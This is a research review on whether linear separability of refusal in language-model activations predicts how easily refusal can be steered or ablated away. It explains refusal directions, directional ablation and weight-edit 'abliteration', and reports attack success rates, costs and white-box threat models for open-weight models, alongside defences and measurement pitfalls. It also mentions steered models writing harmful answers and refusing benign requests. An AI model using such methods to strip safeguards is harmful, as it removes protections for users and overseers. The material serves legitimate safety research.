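# Does linear separability of refusal predict how easily a model's safety behaviour can be steered away?

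## Refusal as a direction in a model's activations

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as a request for working malware. In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers reported that refusal in many open chat models depends on a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. When they erased that direction, the models mostly stopped refusing. Researchers have since asked why some behaviours, and some models, are easier to steer this way than others. One candidate explanation is linear separability, meaning how well a flat boundary divides a model's activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones.

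Separability might predict steerability for a simple reason. If the activations for the two kinds of prompt form tight clusters far apart, the direction from one cluster to the other should be easy to find, and pushing activations along it should move the model from refusing to complying. Whether this holds is harder to determine, and stating the question precisely requires some terminology.

### What refusal training teaches

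A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, and developers later train it to refuse. In the simplest form of refusal training, described by Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, developers fine-tune the model on harmful queries paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the loss, which is the same as for any other fine-tuning: −E[Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)], where x is the prompt, y is the target answer and π is the model's probability for each token of that answer. The training data mix ordinary instructions with harmful prompts and their refusals. According to earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, refusal examples making up about 5% of the mix are often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

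That loss scores only the model's output. It doesn't specify how the model should represent harm internally, so any simple geometry that researchers find there is a by-product. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training refusal and found that the choice of method, not just the data, changed how the models computed refusal.

Training can also create unintended associations. Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, to "refusal triggers", which are cues in the training data that the model learned to associate with refusing. Some of these cues are harmless, so when harmful and harmless prompts separate cleanly in a model's activations, part of the separation may come from these harmless cues rather than from harm.

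Traditional refusal training is also binary. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) say that ChatGPT models traditionally learned a boundary between full compliance and outright refusal. This works badly when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's post on the same work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework and might be planning a Fourth of July display or building explosives. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI instead trained its models to give the safest helpful answer. Researchers first described the refusal direction in models that all predate this change.

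### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Chat models are transformers, a type of network that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 of them. Each layer has two parts: an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that works on each token position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a vector of its own from what is there and adds it on:

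x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃).

The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but that does no processing itself. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. The stream is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones. An activation is the stream's vector at a given layer and token position. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into probabilities for the next token, so whatever makes an answer open with "I'm sorry" must appear in the stream at some point.

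Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but computes that output non-linearly. If someone adds a vector v to the stream halfway through the network, the later layers respond non-linearly to the changed stream, so the change at the final layer is not v or any simple function of v. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on mistaking this additive structure for linearity, concludes that the success of additive edits is an empirical finding that the architecture does not guarantee. Whether geometry predicts that success is also an empirical question, because no theorem links the layout of activations at one layer to what the model will write.

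### Concepts as directions

Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the stream. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts are directions in this space, and that the further a point lies along a direction, the more strongly that concept is present. One point can lie some way along thousands of directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a picture of the Matterhorn, which would score high on "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak". The idea that concepts are directions goes back at least to word vectors in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman".

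The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false, since language models represent the days of the week on a circle, for example. The weak form, that some features are directions, survives only because almost nothing could refute it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. One of their examples is a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's, because the model represented pieces by owner rather than by colour.

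The survey also distinguishes between a feature being readable in the activations and the rest of the network using it. A feature is readable if some linear function of the activations predicts it with small error, and the network uses it if changing the feature changes the output accordingly. This distinction matters a great deal for refusal because linear separability is evidence of readability, while successful steering is evidence of use. A probe can't establish use by itself, so whether separability predicts steering depends on how strongly readability and use are correlated in practice.

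### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The usual estimate of the refusal direction is a subtraction of averages, the difference in means:

r = mean(harmful activations) − mean(harmless activations).

In a toy model whose activations have three numbers, the average activation might be (4, 5, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is r = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

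Additive steering changes an activation h to h + αr, where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the average harmless activation moves to the harmful average, which should make the model more likely to refuse. A negative α moves activations in the opposite direction.

Directional ablation removes whatever component an activation has along the direction:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh).

Suppose a harmful prompt produces the activation h = (7, 1, 2). Its component along r̂ is r̂ᵀh = 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 5. Subtracting 5r̂ = (3, 4, 0) leaves (4, −3, 2), whose component along r̂ is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 0. The third number is unchanged because the third entry of r̂ is 0.

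Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation subtracts each activation's own component along r̂, leaving them all with a component of zero. A classifier that used only this component could then do no better than guess, though other directions could still separate the two classes. Zero is also not the typical value for harmless prompts, whose average component is 1.4 in the toy model. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) describes an affine variant that removes the component and then adds back the harmless prompts' average component, which would turn the example into (4.84, −1.88, 2).

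Editing the model's weights, instead of its activations while it runs, makes ablation permanent. Replacing each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW stops the model from ever writing along r̂. This weight edit is popularly called abliteration.

The vector r depends only on the two averages. In the toy model these are 6.4 and 1.4, a gap of 5. The classes barely overlap if each has a standard deviation of 1, but they overlap heavily if the standard deviation is 5. Both r and the two edits are the same in either case, so finding a refusal direction in a model doesn't show how separable its classes are.

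### What Arditi and colleagues showed

Research on this subject starts with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which covers 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had trained their models to refuse by fine-tuning, others by preference optimisation (training on which of two answers is better). For each model, the researchers found one difference-in-means vector and used it to try both edits.

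The ablation test used the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers areas such as malware, fraud and harassment. Each answer received two scores, one for stock refusal phrases and one from a separate safety classifier, because an answer can avoid "I'm sorry" and still contain nothing harmful. The unedited models refused nearly everything. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and led the models to write unsafe answers. Adding the direction had the opposite effect on 100 harmless instructions, leading the models to refuse requests they normally answer. When asked for three benefits of yoga, a steered Gemma model declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

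The edits left the models' other abilities largely intact. For the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points. TruthfulQA was the exception, with drops of 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

Appending certain odd strings to a harmful request gets models to comply. In an unedited copy of the smallest Qwen model, one such string also reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to roughly its level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. This result covers only one string in one model, but it hints that the direction matters in ordinary use, not only when researchers edit the model.

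The edit's success varied between model families from the start. On 159 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark, the weight edit succeeded 78–84% of the time in three Qwen models and 4–23% of the time in three Llama-2 models, all with their default system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Without those prompts, the Llama-2 figures rose to 61–80%. Arditi and colleagues investigated and doubted that the wording of the prompts fully explained the difference.

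Separability might explain some of the edits' success, but Arditi and colleagues did not compare degrees of separability between models or relate them to how well the edits worked. They looked for a direction that worked in each model, choosing the vector for its effect on behaviour, and found one every time. This is a good existence proof, as they describe it, but testing whether separability predicts steerability would require measuring how both vary. They also leave open what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal.

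Later work uses the same formulas, and some of it reports more than one direction that controls refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies both edits to newer Llama and Qwen models, but splits the prompts slightly differently, averaging over refused and answered prompts instead of harmful and harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work reporting that cones of directions control refusal and that harmfulness is encoded separately. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions that act as a single control on refusal.

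### Who can make such edits

Both edits require access to the model's internals, which depends on how the developer released it. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's interface, and an open-weight model as a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and share. Anyone who has the file can read the activations, average them and change the weights, while an ordinary user of a hosted model can only send and receive text.

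Security researchers call this full access white-box. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, assume an attacker who has the weights, a supply of harmful and harmless prompts, and unlimited time to compute offline. A company that hosts its model can add input filters, rate limits and monitoring, and can cut a user off. Those measures don't protect a downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that whoever runs the model can switch external filters off. OpenAI acknowledges that after it releases an open-weight model, determined attackers could train the refusals away, and the company could neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Editing a model is also cheap, at under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model according to Arditi and colleagues.

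Editing along a refusal direction is mainly a risk for models whose weights are open or have been stolen. Hosted models can still lose their refusals in other ways, through adversarial prompts or through the fine-tuning that some companies sell as a service.

### Three questions in one

"Does separability predict steering?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often gets quoted in support of another.

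One way to study the question is to compare behaviours within the same model and test whether those that separate better are also easier to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) did this with 36 behaviour datasets and found that separation along the difference-in-means line correlated with all three of its measures of steering success. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple separation statistics strongly predict steerability across several model families and datasets, but warns that its analysis is correlational and covers only one steering method. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared layers instead of behaviours. In one small Llama model, it found that the separability of refusal and the effect of steering rose together through the network, with a rank correlation of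 0.945. But in the earliest layers, a linear classifier was already 65–88% accurate while steering had either no effect or a slight effect in the wrong direction.

Someone deciding whether to release a model probably wants to know whether, of two models that both refuse, the one with the cleaner separation will lose its refusals more easily. That question compares models on a single behaviour, so a correlation across behaviours doesn't settle it. The 36 datasets range from well separated to badly overlapping. But if harmful and harmless prompts separate almost perfectly in every refusing model, separation varies too little between models to predict which will lose refusals more easily. Models do differ in how much refusal they keep. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that, after direction-based removal, the newer model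 kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one.

The remaining question is whether refusal becomes harder to remove when a developer deliberately trains a model so that harmful and harmless activations overlap along the refusal direction, while the model still refuses as before. Brugere and colleagues built their defence on the assumption that it does. They could be right even if separability predicts nothing across ordinary models, which may all separate the two kinds of activations about equally well. A strong correlation across ordinary models would not guarantee that they are right, because training that lowers separability also changes other things in the network, and any of those changes might be what protects the refusals.

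## How separability and steering success are measured

To test whether separability predicts steering, researchers need one number for how well the activations separate and another for how far the behaviour moved. They can compute each in several ways, and the choice can change which of two models looks more separable or easier to steer.

### Accuracy and AUC

A linear probe gives each activation x a score, w·x + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is an offset. It labels the prompt harmful if the score is above a threshold, usually zero. Probe accuracy is the share of prompts the probe labels correctly. It depends on the threshold and the mix of prompts as well as the activations. If 90% of the test prompts are harmless, a probe that labels everything harmless is 90% accurate.

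Thresholds also transfer badly between benchmarks. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe prompts in four base models (models before chat training). A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one benchmark caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another, because prompts in the second benchmark scored lower overall.

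AUC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how far apart the two classes are or whether a fixed threshold would keep working. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), rewording the requests lowered one monitor's AUC by at most 0.03. But when the requests it had flagged in plain wording were given a persuasive framing, the monitor flagged only 11% of them.

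AUC can be computed without a trained probe by using each activation's component along the difference-in-means direction as its score.

### Measures of gap and spread

The discriminability index, d′, measures how far apart the classes are along a direction:

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2),

where m₁ and m₂ are the class means along the direction and s₁² and s₂² are the variances. In the toy model above, with its gap of 5, d′ is 5 if each class has a standard deviation of 1, and only 1 if the standard deviation is 5. The index ignores everything outside its one direction. It also ignores the shape of each class, so one broad cluster and two tight ones can get the same value.

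Some papers report a different quantity under nearly the same name. Brugere and colleagues train against the squared gap divided by the sum of the two variances, (m₁ − m₂)²/(s₁² + s₂²), and call it the squared discriminability index. This equals d′²/2 under the definition above. The same paper also reports an ordinary d′ of 5.40 for a small Llama model, which would be about 14.6 under the squared formula. Values from different papers are therefore not comparable until the formulas have been checked.

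The signal-to-noise ratio in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* is

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻),

where μ is the vector between the two class means, Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the classes, and the trace Tr adds up the variances of all the coordinates. The numerator is the squared gap again, but the denominator counts spread in every direction, including directions in which the spread does nothing to blur the classes. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. A gap of 5 still gives d′ = 5, but the SNR is 25/8,192, or about 0.003. The SNR ignores where the noise lies.

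Mahalanobis distance takes account of where it lies:

D = √(μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ),

where Σ is the covariance within the classes. It weighs the gap in each direction against the spread in that direction, and it equals the d′ along the whitened direction, the best closed-form linear classifier. Take the toy gap (3, 4, 0) again, but let the three coordinates vary independently with standard deviations of 1, 4 and 1. Along the mean difference, the spread is √(0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 16) ≈ 3.26, so d′ is about 1.5. The Mahalanobis distance is √(3²/1² + 4²/4²) = √10, about 3.2, because it relies mostly on the first coordinate, where there is little noise. If the classes are normal, the AUC is 0.86 along the mean difference and 0.99 along the whitened direction, for exactly the same activations.

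Mahalanobis distance does not account for the direction of the intervention. Steering and ablation usually act along the difference between the class means, where the classes may overlap much more than the distance indicates. The distance is also hard to estimate, because a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has millions of entries and researchers often have only a few hundred prompts.

The two distances can differ a lot in real models. Brugere and colleagues found a Mahalanobis distance of 18.63 in the small Llama model with a d′ of 5.40. The two distances also don't reliably rank datasets in the same order. Across the 36 behaviour datasets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, d′ along the mean difference had no statistically significant correlation with d′ along the whitened direction.

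### Where accuracy and AUC stop ranking models

For two normal classes with the same spread σ, d′ determines both AUC and the best possible accuracy. Tsatsos derives the AUC by subtracting a random harmless score from a random harmful one. The result is normal with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2, so the chance that it is positive is

AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. For accuracy, the best threshold with equal class sizes is halfway between the means, d′/2 standard deviations from each, so the best accuracy is Φ(d′/2).

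| d′ | Squared gap over summed variances | AUC | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.998 | 0.977 |
| 5.4 | 14.6 | 0.9999 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 32 | above 0.999999 | 0.99997 |

As d′ rises from 2 to 5.4, AUC rises from about 0.92 to above 0.999 and accuracy from about 0.84 to about 0.997. Both are then so close to their maximum of 1 that they can barely increase further. On a test with 300 prompts per class, there would be about two classification errors for a model with d′ = 5.4 and almost certainly none for a model with d′ = 8. The second model's classes are about 1.5 times as far apart, but a difference of two errors could easily be due to chance.

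AUC compresses differences in separation well before it reaches its ceiling of 1. Tsatsos took a probe trained on a base Llama model and applied it unchanged to a successor model. It kept 88% of the d′ that a probe trained on the successor could reach, while its AUC was 0.897 instead of 0.930. At the ceiling, AUC can stay the same even when separation changes a lot. While Brugere and colleagues trained their defence, the Mahalanobis distance fell from 18.63 to 6.14 over 100 steps, but the AUC along the whitened direction stayed at 1.000.

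A saturated AUC also doesn't show which direction is better. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* fitted probes with different amounts of regularisation, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights. With 100 examples per class, every setting reached an AUC of about 1, including one where the probe was nearly identical to the difference-in-means direction. On a pooled evaluation with 2,000 training examples, however, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.741 and the learned direction 0.806.

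So d′ can still rank the models when their accuracy and AUC are all too close to 1 to do so. It must be calculated directly from the means and variances, because inverting the formula above gives an infinite d′ when AUC is exactly 1.

### Why a probe needs controls

A probe can score perfectly on the prompts used to fit it even if their labels are random. If three points lie on a line and the middle one belongs to a different class from its neighbours, no single cut separates the classes. If the points form a triangle in a plane instead, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two. In higher dimensions, fitting a probe to n activations with d coordinates means solving n equations in d unknown weights. If n is no larger than d and the activations are linearly independent, a solution exists for every possible labelling. Activations have thousands of coordinates and experiments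 often use hundreds of prompts, so some flat boundary will nearly always separate the fitted sample perfectly.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* found no overlap between the two classes of activations along the whitened direction, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. But it measured overlap on the same 1,000 activations it had used to find the direction. Because each activation had 4,096 coordinates, far more than the number of activations, a direction with no overlap would exist however the activations were labelled. The size of the gap between the classes may still be informative, and it was smaller for the less steerable behaviour.

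Testing the probe on prompts that were not used to fit it fixes this problem. Shuffling the labels provides a further check. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training a probe on arbitrary labels that the representation holds no information about, so that any learning comes from the probe itself. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats that definition for safety research. Low selectivity suggests that the probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity rather than from the representation. *CG-Probes* (2026) trained probes to grade patients' queries, and their scores fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the grades. Brugere and colleagues used the same idea to set a noise floor. They relabelled a batch at random 50 times to measure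 how much separability appears by accident.

Passing these checks shows that there is a real difference between the classes, but that difference may be something other than harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) illustrates this with prompt length. Its harmful prompts averaged 86.0 characters and its harmless ones 73.8, and length alone gave an AUC of 0.654. A shuffled-label test would correctly detect this as a real signal.

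The remedy is to test probes on harmless prompts that otherwise match the harmful ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models and got accuracies of 98.8–100% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95%. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Across three of the models, the probes labelled only 8–37% of these rewrites correctly and labelled the rest harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The probes had learned how harmful requests in those datasets are usually phrased. They detected between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from benchmarks they hadn't been trained on.

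Tsatsos's results are less discouraging. The main benchmark, XSTest, puts alarming words in both classes. For example, it pairs a safe prompt about how to kill a Python process with an unsafe one about how to kill a person. Tsatsos also held out whole types of prompt at a time. The probes still reached AUCs of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text, so they detected something beyond vocabulary. On a second benchmark, their advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, so part of what they detected was the appearance of harm.

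Matched prompts also bring scores down from near-perfect levels. AUCs of 0.88–0.93 correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.6–2.1, a range where AUC can still rank models. The d′ of 5.40 from Brugere and colleagues compares harmful requests with ordinary instructions on unrelated topics. The models and directions also differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but much of the near-perfect separability in this literature probably comes from easy prompt sets.

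### Steerability as a slope

Studies that compare many behaviours usually measure steering on multiple-choice questions. For a question x, one answer y⁺ shows the behaviour and the other, y⁻, doesn't. The model assigns each possible next token a raw score called a logit, and the outcome is the difference

m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻).

Researchers add λμ to the activations for several values of the steering strength λ, average m over the test questions at each value, and fit a straight line. Steerability is the slope of that line. If the average m is −1 at λ = −1, 0.5 at λ = 0 and 2 at λ = 1, the slope is 1.5. For a question whose m changes by this average amount, each unit increase in λ multiplies the odds of y⁺ over y⁻ by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Using the slope has the advantage that a model's existing lean towards the behaviour doesn't raise its score.

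An average steering effect can hide samples that move in the wrong direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors*, about a third of the samples did so, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. The thesis therefore reports the share of these "anti-steerable" samples separately.

The correlation between SNR and steerability may also be partly circular. One unit of λ means one full copy of μ, so behaviours with a longer μ get a bigger push, and the length of μ is also the numerator of the SNR. *Signatures of Steerability* checked for this on its personality datasets by correlating the numerator and the denominator with steerability separately. The full ratio correlated more strongly with steerability than either part did in five of six models, so the length of μ doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

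For refusal, the bigger worry is that the slope is based on the model's choice between two given answers, so it doesn't measure what the model would write. *Signatures of Steerability* also did not test whether steered models remained fluent. The two classes in these studies are activations for the same question followed by one answer or the other, rather than activations for harmful and harmless prompts. A correlation between separability and slope on such data is therefore indirect evidence about whether a model would start answering harmful requests.

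### Refusal drop and judged harm

The direct way to measure steering success is to have the model write replies to harmful requests before and after the intervention. Refusal drop is the refusal rate before minus the rate after, so it can't exceed the rate the model started with. Suppose one model goes from refusing 98% of requests to 8%, and another from 60% to 5%. The drops are 90 and 55 points, but both models have lost about 92% of their refusals. If we compared only the drops, the first model would seem much easier to steer, when the difference may be that its developer trained it to refuse more. Reporting the refusal rates before and after the intervention avoids this problem.

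A harm score measures whether the reply gives the user what the request sought. Brugere and colleagues scored this with StrongREJECT, a language model fine-tuned for the task. The refusal drop and the harm score conflict when an intervention damages the model. For example, a reply of repeated fragments contains no refusal, so it adds to the refusal drop and makes the intervention look successful. The harm score counts the same reply as safe because nothing in it is harmful, which makes the intervention look like a failure.

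Brugere and colleagues therefore had a second model judge whether each reply was coherent and whether it directly answered the question. These checks changed the picture considerably. One defended Gemma model had a harm score of just 0.007 under attack, but only 17% of its replies answered the question. A defended Llama model scored 0.003 and refused about 87% of benign requests. To keep such models from ranking first, the researchers combined the measures:

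(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × (share of the original MMLU score kept, at most 1).

Here over-refusal is the share of benign requests that the model refuses. Taking the minimum prevents a good score on one measure from making up for a very low score on another. The minimum is sensible for comparing defences, but it mixes the strength of refusal with general quality, so it is a poor choice for testing what separability predicts.

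### When refusal detectors disagree

The measured refusal rate depends on how refusals are counted. The method that takes the least computation is to search for stock phrases, as Arditi and colleagues did. The version that Brugere and colleagues tested looks for 23 strings, such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", in the first 150 characters of the reply. The alternative is to show a language model the request and the reply and ask whether the reply refuses.

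They ran both detectors on replies to 500 harmful prompts from two versions of a small Llama model, one trained with their own defence, INSEP, and the other with an earlier one called ART. They report that the detectors agreed on 88% of the INSEP replies and 65% of the ART replies. (Their published counts, 443 of 497 and 320 of 500, work out at 89% and 64%.)

Almost all the disagreements were refusals that the judge detected and the phrase search missed. The phrase search gave the INSEP model a refusal rate of 68%, and the judge gave it 79%. For the ART model, the rates were 1.6% and 37%. If both detectors had given the original model the same refusal rate, their measurements of the ART model's drop in refusals would differ by about 36 points.

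Neither detector was consistently better. The researchers read the disputed replies and found that the judge was wrong in 41 of the 54 INSEP cases. In 37 of these, it had marked a harmful answer as a refusal. One such reply gave steps for stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations, with a warning to consider the consequences first. In the ART cases, the phrase search was wrong 173 times out of 180, and the other seven replies were too ambiguous or broken to settle. The researchers assumed that the detectors were right wherever they agreed, so these counts omit any mistakes they shared.

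How most of the ART cases are classified depends on what counts as a refusal. In 163 of them, the model said something like it wasn't sure what the user wanted but was happy to help. That reply contains no stock refusal phrase, and the model neither declined nor helped. When the researchers asked the model to continue or repeated the request, none of the 163 conversations produced a harmful answer, and in 159 the model repeated its non-answer word for word.

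## The argument that linearly encoded refusal is easier to remove

People who expect separable refusal to be fragile argue that a direction that separates the classes well is easy to find and that deleting it will stop the model from refusing. Brugere and colleagues based their defence on the same reasoning in reverse. If the classes overlap along the difference in means, the direction an attacker estimates will capture little of what distinguishes them, so deleting it should leave refusal in place.

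The argument needs four premises:

1. A small number of examples is enough to estimate the direction.
2. Later layers use that same direction to determine whether the model refuses.
3. No other route through the network carries the decision.
4. Removing the direction leaves the model's other abilities intact.

Separability directly supports only the premise about estimation. The other three premises are about what the rest of the network does with the activations, and no statistic computed from activations at one layer can settle that. Arditi and colleagues found evidence for all four in their 13 models, but they got it by editing the models and observing the results.

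### Same separability, opposite outcomes

A toy example shows that perfect linear separability does not guarantee easy removal. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. Harmless prompts are at (0, 0), half of the harmful prompts are malware requests at (4, 0), and the other half are fraud requests at (0, 4). The difference in means is (2, 2). Every harmful prompt has a component of 2.83 along that direction and every harmless prompt has 0, so the classes separate perfectly.

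Ablating the direction moves the malware requests to (2, −2) and the fraud requests to (−2, 2). If the later layers trigger a refusal when the two numbers add up to more than 1, the model now complies with everything, because both sums are 0. If they trigger a refusal when either number is above 1, the model still refuses every request it refused before. The original activations are identical in the two cases, so any measure of separability has the same value in both.

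In real models too, the direction that detects a behaviour best may not be the one that steers it best. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared difference-in-means directions with directions from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They scaled both so that one unit of steering moved the average activation of one class to the average of the other. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression detected better and the difference in means steered better. The pattern reversed for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which they attribute partly to the training data. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection.

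The premise about other abilities also needs its own evidence, because two classes can separate cleanly along a direction that the model also uses for something else. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered 50 behaviours in a Llama model of the same size, over a wide range of strengths, and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 under steering, compared with about 88 when they prompted for the behaviour. Removing refusal seems to do much less damage, judging by the small changes in MMLU that Arditi and colleagues measured, but nobody could have predicted that from its separability.

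### How many examples the direction needs

The link between separability and estimation can be made exact. Suppose someone averages n harmful and n harmless activations, all sampled independently. The estimated direction is μ + ε, where μ is the true difference between the class means and ε is the sampling error. The expected squared length of the error is

E‖ε‖² = (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)/n.

The squared length of μ divided by this quantity is n × SNR, using the signal-to-noise ratio defined earlier. The cosine between the estimated and true directions (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) is then roughly

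√(n·SNR / (1 + n·SNR)).

In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, d′ was 5 and the SNR was about 0.003. With 100 prompts per class the expected cosine is about 0.48, and with 1,000 it is about 0.87. So a small sample can give a poor estimate of the true direction even when the two classes are almost perfectly separable along it. The number of examples needed depends on the total spread of the activations, so the SNR is more relevant to this premise than d′.

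In practice, a modest sample is often enough to estimate a steering vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on 36 behaviours in one Llama 2 chat model, Joschka Braun compared steering vectors computed from subsets of 500 activation pairs with the vector from all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150, though drawing the subsets from the same 500 pairs inflates the agreement a little. The vectors for more steerable behaviours also converged with fewer pairs, as we would expect if the argument is right.

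Another result in the thesis complicates the argument. Braun built vectors for each behaviour from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a prefilled answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, so some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet no format produced clearly better steering than the others, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one format tended to be easy with the rest. If several quite different directions can shift a behaviour about equally well, finding one that works is weak evidence that it is the only one that matters.

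### Unreliable steering

Researchers began looking for predictors of steerability because steering was less reliable than average results suggested. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each input separately, across 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and introduced the slope measure of steerability that later studies use. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs, and some behaviours were barely steerable.

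Part of the variation came from the multiple-choice format. The researchers had randomised which option showed the behaviour so that the vector wouldn't simply encode the letter A or B, but some behaviours were still easier to steer when the matching answer was A and others when it was B. In the many datasets with yes-or-no answers, the models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes". These biases explained a large share of the variation between inputs for some datasets and little for others.

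Tan and colleagues also found that the behaviours that steered well in Llama mostly steered well in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.769. When they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.586. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. That led others to ask which feature of the dataset determines it, and separation was an obvious candidate.

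### Separation across behaviours

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 multiple-choice datasets with the same Llama 2 model. For each behaviour, they built the vector from 250 training pairs and calculated d′ along it. They then steered the model on 500 held-out questions. Behaviours with a higher d′ had larger steering effects, and steering pushed fewer of their inputs the wrong way. In the longer thesis version, d′ also correlated with each behaviour's steerability rank, and all three rank correlations were statistically significant.

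Steering worked much better on some behaviours than on others. For the six most steerable, it raised the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour, relative to the other answer, by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, but it had the opposite effect on 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs. For the six least steerable, it had the opposite effect on about half of inputs, and the average effect was negative with some prompt formats. Along the difference-in-means line, activations for the steerable behaviours formed two tight clusters, while those for the least steerable overlapped heavily.

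A second measure also predicted steering. For each pair, Braun and colleagues calculated the cosine between the difference in activations and the overall steering vector. One vector can represent all these differences if they point roughly the same way, but otherwise they partly cancel in the average. In the thesis, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

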